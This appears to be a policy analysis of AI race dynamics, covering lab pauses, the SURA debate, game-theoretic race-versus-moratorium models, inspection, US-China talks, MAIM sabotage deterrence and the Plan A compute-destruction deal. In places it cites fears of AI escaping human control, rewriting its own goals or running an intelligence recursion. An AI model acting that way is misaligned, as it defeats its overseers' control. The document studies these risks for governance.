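After a conference in October, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Curve Bends You* that lab employees were still "freaking out" and that the companies were trying to do something about the pace, but that the government was in the way for now. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI through regulation.

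Nautilus describes a proposal from more than two dozen researchers for manufacturers to stop making chips that can train new models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. The pause would last about ten years. The researchers think such a rule could work because a few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain. The rule addresses the commitment problem by making a promise to pause harder to break, but somebody would still have to impose it on the chipmakers.

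The companies kept releasing models. By the time Anthropic went public in November, it had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had released two new models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. OpenAI's September stoppage had therefore not prevented it from releasing a successor to the model it shelved. A release does not prove that a company was developing at full speed, but nothing in this record suggests that any of them was holding back to let safety research catch up.

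Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. He listed five elements that legislation should include at a minimum, and said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. Rivals can hardly check Amodei's claim, because nobody outside Anthropic can observe the lead it would otherwise have had.

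Amodei also described a way for good practices to spread without any agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives rivals a commercial reason to copy a safeguard, but it is less likely to make them slow down. A lab can adopt a better safety test without falling behind, but it may lose its place in the race if it slows down. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that it could set an example from second place.

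In early December, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figure could help with pacing, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A shared measure of progress would make an agreement on speed easier to check. But base models have not yet had the training that turns them into agents, so their perplexity would miss progress from reinforcement learning, the work OpenAI and Anthropic had paused in August.

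### Should one company stop alone?

No company in this episode stopped development to get others to stop. The writer Scott Alexander argued in the autumn that none should have to. His essay "Against SURA" attacks a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which he defines as the view that companies worried about AI should stop regardless of what their rivals do, that worried employees should resign even from safety jobs, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

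Mowshowitz summarizes the essay's reasoning, though he disagrees with it. Alexander's Plan A is a global pause, which he considers best but unlikely. In Plan C, there is no pause, and the companies that take the danger seriously get as far ahead as they can, then use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe before others catch up. Alexander argues that if those companies stop alone, they give up Plan C for a small improvement in the chances of Plan A. He had already distinguished a mutual pause from a unilateral one in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In it, a supporter of a mutual pause tries to discuss the idea with an opponent who keeps treating it as a proposal for America to stop alone.

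Plan C depends on the size of the lead. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, finds it "extremely wild" to expect a solution within a lead of 6 to 12 months. Recent leads have been shorter than that, so the companies could have less time for safety work than either side of the exchange assumes.

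Mowshowitz agrees that people should pursue a global pause while preparing for it to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that each resignation or call to stop weakens the fallback plan. He argues that Alexander describes what would happen if every careful person left, while an individual has to consider the effect of one more departure. He adds that people who quit while raising an alarm draw attention to the danger. He also rejects the defence that somebody else would build the dangerous system anyway.

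Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C amounts to racing in practice, because its supporters believe that they are the good side and must therefore be first, and their rivals can believe the same about themselves. Tan's model partly supports this objection, since a company has more reason to deploy early if it thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

Labs also have options between stopping for good and continuing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a lab stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. The lab would define the pause itself, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone, and later adapt it to fit what others do. If nobody else paused, it would resume training.

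A rough calculation shows what the right to resume is worth. Suppose that the future goes well with a chance of 75% if a careful company keeps racing, 65% if it leaves the race for good and the others continue, and 95% if everyone pauses. If q is the chance that the others follow, stopping for good is better than racing when

$$0.95q+0.65(1-q)>0.75,$$

which requires q to be above one third. Now suppose that the company pauses for only a few months and resumes if nobody follows, having lost part of its lead, so that the chance of a good future is 73% instead of 65%. The pause is then worthwhile if q is above about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the threshold falls whenever a failed pause does less damage than a permanent exit.

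A conditional pause also gives rivals a better reason to follow. If a company leaves for good, its competitors can win the whole prize by continuing. If it plans to return, they have to choose between a shared pause and a renewed race, much as the threat of retaliation supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Rivals still gain some ground while they decide, so the pause has to be long enough for them to respond but short enough that the company doesn't fall too far behind.

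Irving does not think that companies would find it easy to promise a conditional pause. They would have to decide whether rivals had followed, and he argues that companies seldom act on evidence that is so ambiguous and depends on reasoning about other players. For example, if Anthropic had announced a conditional pause in mid-September 2026, it would have had to decide whether OpenAI's stoppage after an accident and Meta's delayed launch counted as following. An unconditional pause does not require this judgement, so Irving concludes that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to obtain.

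In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates with China. He wants research to resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as is safely possible. Dario Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks Amodei is relying mainly on a domestic slowdown, and replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

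### The charge of a cartel

If the companies slow down together instead, critics can accuse them of running a cartel. The Tribune asks whether American antitrust law would allow the largest firms to restrict production jointly, and suspects Amodei of trying to head off stricter regulation. A leak in October gave that suspicion some support by revealing that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. In his November essay, however, Amodei presented his five elements as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of other AI laws.

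The companies would gain from a common limit. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint value, much as a cartel tries to maximise joint profit. But an ordinary cartel gains by selling less and charging more, while Gan's labs gain because a catastrophe becomes less likely. The rule also raises customers' share of computing power from 45% to almost 95%. Customers would get more use of current models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot be used to determine whether they would be better off overall.

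US law does not rule out all cooperation of this kind. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their effects case by case. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings under the Accord, which are meant to cover safety standards rather than speed, may raise antitrust concerns. A private agreement to limit research would face more antitrust risk.

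A legal limit would answer the charge of collusion, and the employees asked the government in their letter to help develop the tools for one. But the leading companies could still shape the limit to suit themselves. A cap on only the most capable systems would let followers catch up, which a cartel of leaders would be unlikely to want. A rule that slowed everyone equally would keep the current leaders ahead and prolong their control of the technology.

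## Two states choosing between a race and a moratorium

A law that slowed American companies would not bind Chinese ones, or vice versa, so each government has to guess what the other will do before it decides how fast its own country should go. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models this as a game in which two states each choose once, either to race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work, or to pause. If both pause, there is a moratorium.

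### A frontrunner and a laggard

The frontrunner leads the laggard by Δ, a single number for its advantage in such things as computing power, research progress and economic size. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning the race is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

This is a logistic contest function, where σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. When σ is close to zero, even a tiny lead decides the race, but as σ grows large, the two states' chances of winning become nearly even.

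A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, so its ASI never causes a disaster. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its ASI causes a disaster 15% of the time. In return, it gains a boost over a rival that pauses:

$$B=\frac{1-s}{\sigma}.$$

When only one state races, the frontrunner's chance is calculated from Δ/σ + B if the frontrunner races and from Δ/σ − B if the laggard does. If Δ and σ are both 0.15, then Δ/σ and B are both 1, so a laggard that races alone exactly cancels the frontrunner's lead.

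| Choices | Frontrunner wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 73% | 0% |
| Only the frontrunner races | 88% | 13% |
| Only the laggard races | 50% | 7.5% |
| Both race | 73% | 15% |

A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both states −C. At W = 1 the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0, so C measures how much worse a disaster is than domination by the rival. The two are equally bad at C = 0, and at C = 1 a disaster is as much worse than domination as domination is worse than victory.

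### How bad a disaster has to be

With W = 1 and C = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the frontrunner's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.43, 0.35 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.62, −0.01 | 0.47, 0.08 |

The frontrunner would pause if the laggard did. The laggard does better by racing whether or not the frontrunner pauses, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 27% to 50%. The frontrunner therefore races too, and both end up worse off than under a moratorium. Only the laggard is tempted to break a moratorium, so this is not quite a prisoner's dilemma.

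For higher values of C, the laggard's temptation disappears as well. It pauses in response to a pause if

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)P-1,$$

and it pauses even in response to a race if

$$C\ge\frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)P-1.$$

The frontrunner's thresholds have the same form, with 1 − P in place of P. In the example they come to:

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
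|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | C at least 0.13 | C at least 1.62 |
| Laggard | C at least 2.08 | C at least 6.12 |

Below 1.62, both states race. Between 1.62 and 2.08, the frontrunner pauses alone and lets the laggard catch up, because it fears a disaster more than losing. At 2.08 and above, a moratorium is the only equilibrium, and neither state needs a treaty to keep to it.

A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier to reach. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard joins once the disaster cost reaches 1.16 instead of 2.08. Raising σ from 0.15 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 2.08 to 1.39. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes σ as doubt about whether anyone can build ASI, but in the formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the race. The paper bases its 15% risk from racing on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5% and the boost from racing correspondingly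 smaller, the laggard would join only at a disaster cost of 3.14.

Nobody knows what value of C a government has in mind. The paper argues that the perceived cost is rising, citing opinion polls, warnings from researchers and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Most of this government action came before the present US administration took office. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). A leader who thinks a disaster is very unlikely has little reason to pause, however bad it would be.

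### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

If the two states are level, they have the same thresholds. Each will pause if the other does once C reaches 1.11, and will pause even if the other races once C reaches 3.87. Below 1.11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.11 and 3.87, it is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which both a race and a moratorium are equilibria.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) for the first view, that each state gains by continuing even if both would be better off stopping. The US administration reasons similarly. Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier.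 If he is right, America would lose protection from those attacks, as well as the race, if it paused.

Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), where mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Martin and Kelly reach the same conclusion about restraint in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026). In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root shows that one family of models can lead to either conflict or cooperation. A single prisoner's dilemma between America and China ends in mutual sabotage, but adding dangers that accumulate over time can create conditions for cooperation.

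Supporters and critics of racing disagree about T, the temptation payoff, which a state gets by racing while its rival holds back. For two evenly matched states, a moratorium is worth 0.50 to each, while racing alone is worth 0.51 at C = 1 and 0.40 at C = 2. Supporters think a lone racer gains lasting dominance. Katzke and Futerman think a war or a machine that nobody controls is more likely, which would make T smaller than the reward for mutual restraint.

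Both camps can agree about S, the payoff to a state that pauses while its rival races. At C = 2, S is 0.05, less than the 0.13 from a joint race. A government that accepts every warning about loss of control can therefore still race if it is convinced that its rival will. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

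David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denies that America could ever have that confidence. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His objection would hold even in a stag hunt. Good inspections would remove it, but they would not address Trump's claim that the winner wins everything, which concerns T, the payoff from racing while the other side stops.

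### Second place, or a freeze

Under the moratorium in this model, the frontrunner still builds a safe ASI 73% of the time, and at W = 1 it then dominates the laggard. By agreeing to the moratorium, the laggard therefore gets a safer race that it will probably lose. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place, and argues that America must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

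Suppose instead that a moratorium freezes the race, leaving each state with a payoff of 0.5, midway between victory and domination by the rival, and that the other payoffs stay the same. The laggard would then join at any disaster cost C, as long as the frontrunner did too, because racing alone is never worth more than 0.43 to the laggard. The frontrunner would join if the laggard did only if C were at least 1.88, compared with 0.13 before.

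This helps explain why people disagree about which country would be harder to persuade. The supporter of a mutual pause in the dialogue on Astral Codex Ten says that China has the stronger incentive to stop, because it is losing. That is true of a freeze, but not of a pause that ends when the leader has made its system safe. Negotiators would have to settle which they were offering, and a freeze would also need a rule for ending it. The supporter suggests agreeing in advance on the danger signs that would start the pause and the safety controls that would end it.

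### What inspectors would have to find

If C is above 2.08 in the original example, the laggard would keep to the moratorium even if cheating could not be detected. Verification matters at lower values. At C = 1, the laggard gets 0.35 from racing in secret and 0.27 from complying, but the frontrunner would also race if it found out. Between 1.62 and 2.08, detection would deter cheating only if it led to some other penalty, because the frontrunner would rather stay paused than race back.

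Inspectors would mainly need to detect the training of more capable systems. The supporter on Astral Codex Ten would let both countries keep running existing models, so a busy data centre would not prove a violation, and inspectors would have to know what its chips were doing. They would also have to look for research that needs less hardware, such as work on better training methods, and for AI systems doing that research.

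The supporter proposes that each country monitor the other's data centres, and claims this would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that states can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, power and cooling. Inspectors could compare these sites with records of chip sales and audit the work inside on site.

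These methods have gaps. Chinese organisations have rented computing power in overseas data centres, a practice that new American rules try to restrict, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Inspections confined to Chinese territory would miss this, and sales records would not show smuggled chips. A state could also split its work among many smaller sites or present training as ordinary use. Sacks is therefore right that a promise would be hard to check, but "can't verify" is too strong if it means that a violation of any size could stay hidden.

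World Journal, in *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* (2026), warns that one undetected violation of a moratorium could reverse who is ahead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, which gives a rough deadline for detecting a breach. If America stopped completely and China secretly continued at its old speed, China would catch up in about seven months, or about 14 if America only halved its speed. If China's research ran twelve times as fast because AI had taken it over, seven months' progress would take about two and a half weeks. Inspectors would have to find the breach well before China caught up, because America would also need time to confirm it and restart.

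The two-state model allows more time to detect cheating. Suppose that C = 1, the laggard cheats from the start, and the frontrunner races as soon as it finds out. If boost and risk both build up in proportion to the time a state spends racing, the laggard gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than about 69% of the race. But pausing slows a state only a little in this model. A complete halt would slow it far more, so the deadline in months is the better guide for a halt. Tan also warns that discovery close to the end could lead the losing side to rush.

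### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have discussed only steps far short of a moratorium. They held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill Bishop recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. Talks resumed in September 2026 under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. After a summit in Washington that month, both sides announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

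The incident channel still needed rules. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) expected the November talks to cover a shared grading of risks, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for failing to report. On 10 November, Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working.

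Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement concerns who makes decisions in war and leaves both states free to develop AI as fast as they like. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety.

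UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear in early December. Before the Shenzhen meeting, *The Straits Times* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

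China has responded negatively in public to the idea of a slowdown. World Journal reported in September that China had dismissed it on official occasions as a delaying tactic by large American AI companies. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. A state that is behind would be similarly suspicious if it expected a pause to preserve the leader's advantage. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace.

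They did accept some limits. Xi had warned in July about loss of control and called for international rules on advanced AI. Gong favoured mandatory incident reporting, and Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's November essay proposed a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, which partly overlaps with these positions. But such a rule would be harder to enforce than a limit on new data centres, because inspectors would have to examine the research itself.

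## Sabotage as a way to stop a rival

A state that trusts neither a rival's promises nor the inspectors could try to disable the rival's AI project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) that the threat of such sabotage could keep any state from using AI to dominate the others. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state watches its rivals' projects and is ready to disrupt any that comes close to giving its owner dominance, with anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from seeking dominance. Superintelligence would then come later, and control over AI would stay divided among several states.

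The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither of two nuclear powers will attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics who took the comparison too literally. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts beforehand to stop a project, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also has a more modest aim, since it only has to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

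### When a strike pays

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state that expects to fall behind attacks while it still can. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

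Suppose that A is ahead and B is deciding whether to strike A's project. Remaining independent is worth 1 to B, domination by A is worth 0, and a major war is worth −4. If B does nothing, A will dominate it with probability p, so waiting is worth 1 − p. A strike starts a major war 10% of the time. If there is no war, the strike ends A's project 80% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. B does better by striking when

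$$0.9\,(1-0.2p)-0.1\times 4 > 1-p,$$

which is true when p is above 61%. If the chance of war were 20% instead of 10%, a strike would never pay, even if B were certain that A would otherwise dominate it.

A's promise to leave B alone could help prevent sabotage if B believed it. Suppose B thinks A has an 80% chance of gaining the power to dominate. B would hold off on sabotage if it thought there was about a one in four chance that A would then leave it alone. Even that fairly low level of trust is more than A can create with a promise alone.

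B's decision also depends on timing. Suppose p is 80%, and B will know for certain within a year whether A's project will bring domination. If a strike would be just as effective then, waiting is worth 0.46 and striking now is worth 0.36, so B waits. But if A is moving its project to protected sites, where a strike would succeed only 20% of the time, a strike in a year won't be worthwhile. Waiting is then worth only 0.20, so B strikes now. Protecting a data centre can therefore provoke an attack on it, which is one reason MAIM's supporters advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

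### Root's sequence of games

Root models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games, each adding something to the one before. The payoffs below are illustrative and not Root's own. "Acting" means sabotaging the rival, except in the fourth row, where it means launching a strike. Where only one state acts, its payoff is listed first.

| Game | Neither acts | One acts | Both act | Stable outcomes |
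|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Both sabotage |
| Decisive new weapons | 3, 3 | 8, −4 | 1, 1 | Both sabotage |
| Repeated rounds | 30, 30 | 40, 0 | 10, 10 | Both sabotage |
| Pre-emptive strikes | 1, 1 | 0, −6 | −3, −3 | Neither strikes, or both strike |
| Shared danger | 3, 3 | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | Neither sabotages, or both sabotage |

The single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Root finds that cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but they sabotage each other instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for a better outcome. In MAIM, sabotage is a response to a bid for dominance, so nobody has to carry out the threat if it works. In the single round, both states choose at the same time, so neither can make its choice depend on the other's, and both projects suffer.

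Root then adds "wonder weapons", new arms that a breakthrough in AGI could make possible and that would upset the military balance. In the table, they double the payoff from sabotaging alone and make the victim much worse off. The outcome stays the same but is harder to change. A penalty of just over 1 for sabotage would be enough to make both states stop in the single round, but with the new weapons it has to be more than 5.

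Repetition makes the rivalry worse in Root's analysis, although it helped the players in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. The difference may lie in whether the victim can retaliate. The third row assumes ten rounds on average and a victim that never recovers and so cannot retaliate. The saboteur gets 4 in every round and the victim gets nothing, so repetition only makes the stakes ten times as large. Even if the victim could recover, decisive weapons would make cooperation harder to sustain. With the payoffs in the second row, the threat of permanent retaliation works only if the chance of another round is at least 71%, compared with one third in the first row.

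In a pre-emptive strike, unlike a preventive one, the attacker thinks its rival is about to attack. In the fourth row, the two states are already sabotaging each other and each get a payoff of 1. Neither would gain by striking a rival that was going to wait. But being struck first is so damaging that each should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 25%. A false alarm could therefore start a war that neither side wanted.

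In the last game, Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems or AI that does not do what its makers intended. These dangers could create the conditions for cooperation. Suppose that sabotage and the race that goes with it reduce each country's payoff by an extra amount, whether one country is responsible or both, and that this amount starts at zero and grows by 0.5 a year. After two years it exceeds 1, and sabotaging a cooperative rival no longer gives a higher payoff than cooperating. The table shows the game after four years, when it has become a stag hunt and each side will cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

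The shared danger can also be a reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state could lose control of its AI during what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all the research on their successors. That would give even the state's allies cause for alarm. Sabotage that stopped the more reckless of two projects would reduce the danger to both countries, whereas the last row assumes that sabotage always increases it.

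### What the threat depends on

The threat works only if a state can detect a rival's project in time and stop it. The rival must also know roughly what would provoke an attack, and its retaliation must stay limited. Critics question several of these conditions.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that such a scheme assumes outsiders can detect a certain level of progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. David Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They add that if those projections are wrong, states can set an earlier limit, provided they can see enough of each other's work. An earlier limit solves the timing problem, but it means threatening to attack a project that is still some way from being dangerous.

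A state that sees a dangerous project also has to be able to stop it. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the size and heat of frontier ones make them hard to shelter underground. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a rival could spread its computing over many sites, and an attack on all of them would look like the start of a war.

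There is also a dispute over the red line, the act that would provoke sabotage. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, which is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the red line for AI, but they deny that deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a laboratory can hand research over to machines one task at a time, so its rivals may disagree about whether the recursion has begun.

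Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks don't make clear how far a rival may go, a country can use a small act of sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who was responsible, since the project stops either way. But an anonymous attack can hardly serve as a warning, because the victim cannot tell whose limit it crossed. The victim may also retaliate against the wrong country.

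Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a credible threat of sabotage might still fail to deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose A's project is worth 100 to A if it succeeds, and B has an 80% chance of sabotaging it. Going ahead is then worth 20 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so A goes ahead unless sabotage would also do more than 25 worth of other damage to A.

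Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should reserve the threat for especially risky methods. If B tolerates a slower kind of development that is worth 40 to A, A does better by choosing it, even if A would lose only the project to sabotage. The threat is therefore more useful for steering a rival towards safer methods than for making it abandon AI. A state that went ahead with a risky method anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

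Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state could attack too early because of poor intelligence, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that a race would create the risk of early attacks with or without MAIM. They recommend that states agree on steps of escalation, starting with mild ones, and discuss what each side would not tolerate. Whether this approach reduces the risk of war depends on whether states would have attacked without it. MAIM would give a government that had never planned sabotage a reason to prepare for it. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

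### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

An agreement could also use the threat of sabotage as its penalty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI proposed in *Time* that countries agree to halt frontier development and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A with a less violent penalty. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but think people can slow it until the world is ready.

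Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained the penalty in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both countries would declare their large data centres and publish what happens in those used for research, so that each could quickly detect a breach. But they would keep building data centres during the deal. A country that is one year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal collapses in 2033, because it would have much more computing power.

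The deal therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and suggests two ways to arrange it. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Or each country could build its new data centres near its rival, with the American ones in, say, Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Either way, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, without having to fire missiles at each other's home territory.

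Fudenberg and Koh mention MAIM and Plan A together as proposals to sustain cooperation by threatening a rival's data centres. The main difference is whether states consent to being vulnerable. Under MAIM, a state finds its own way to attack, and its rival may try to remove the weakness. Under Plan A, both states build the weakness in, so neither has to strike early for fear of losing the chance. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan is meant for two countries that do not trust each other at all.

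Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerability does not necessarily bring stability. A country might seize or destroy its rival's data centres during a false alarm, for fear of losing its own. This objection is weaker if chips need a code from abroad, because a country that has just lost its data centres can still shut down its rival's by withholding the code, so striking first brings no advantage. It is stronger if the method is seizing buildings, because the first country to move might capture working chips. With either method, a false alarm could still destroy a great deal of wealth.

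The penalty may also be too severe to use against minor breaches. On the scale used earlier, where independence is worth 1 and domination 0, suppose that a country's new data centres are worth 0.3 to it and that destroying its rival's means losing its own. Even with no risk of war, it should destroy them only if the breach would otherwise have more than a 30% chance of leading to its domination. If its data centres come to be worth 0.6, the threshold rises to 60%. Kokotajlo expects the economic loss to be significant from the start and to grow, and intends the penalty as a last resort. A rival could therefore commit minor breaches without much fear of it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for describing the means of surveillance and mutual destruction in detail but offering no procedures for making decisions. Governments would need such procedures most when they disagreed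 about a minor breach.

The penalty also could not reach a secret project outside the declared data centres. Kokotajlo estimates that the declared centres would contain about 99% of the computing power useful for AI, and that a secret project using the rest could not overtake the open projects within a couple of years. He argues that if so little computing power were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the large projects could already do it in a few months, and the world would be in even more danger without a deal. He accepts that a secret project could achieve much more over decades. The deal is meant to last about ten years, during which a secret project could read all the published research.

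The plan's greatest danger is that the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Suppose catastrophe has a 5% chance if the deal holds and a 60% chance if it collapses into a faster race. If the chance without a deal is also 60%, the deal is worth trying however fragile it is. If the chance without a deal is only 10%, the deal makes the world safer only if its chance of collapsing is below 9%. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not escape human control in the present race, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A.

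The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to follow. He expects this to slow China too, because much of its progress comes from copying American work. If he is right, the first part of a slowdown would not require threats.

Plan A is intended to prevent anyone from controlling the most capable systems alone. Its slower pace and published research would let other companies and countries catch up. It would do much less to delay the loss of human jobs. In the scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s, when systems outperform top human experts, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The rest live on a citizens' dividend funded by the growth the machines produce.

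## Governments and developers: who can overrule whom

A government can keep a deal with a rival state only if its own developers follow the deal, and it cannot use machines that a company refuses to supply. Control inside a country therefore depends on bargaining between the government and developers. The government can pass laws, choose what to buy and, as a last resort, seize a company or its computers by force. The developer has the staff who understand the systems, acts faster than officials, and can refuse to sell or try to move abroad.

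### Outside options and threats

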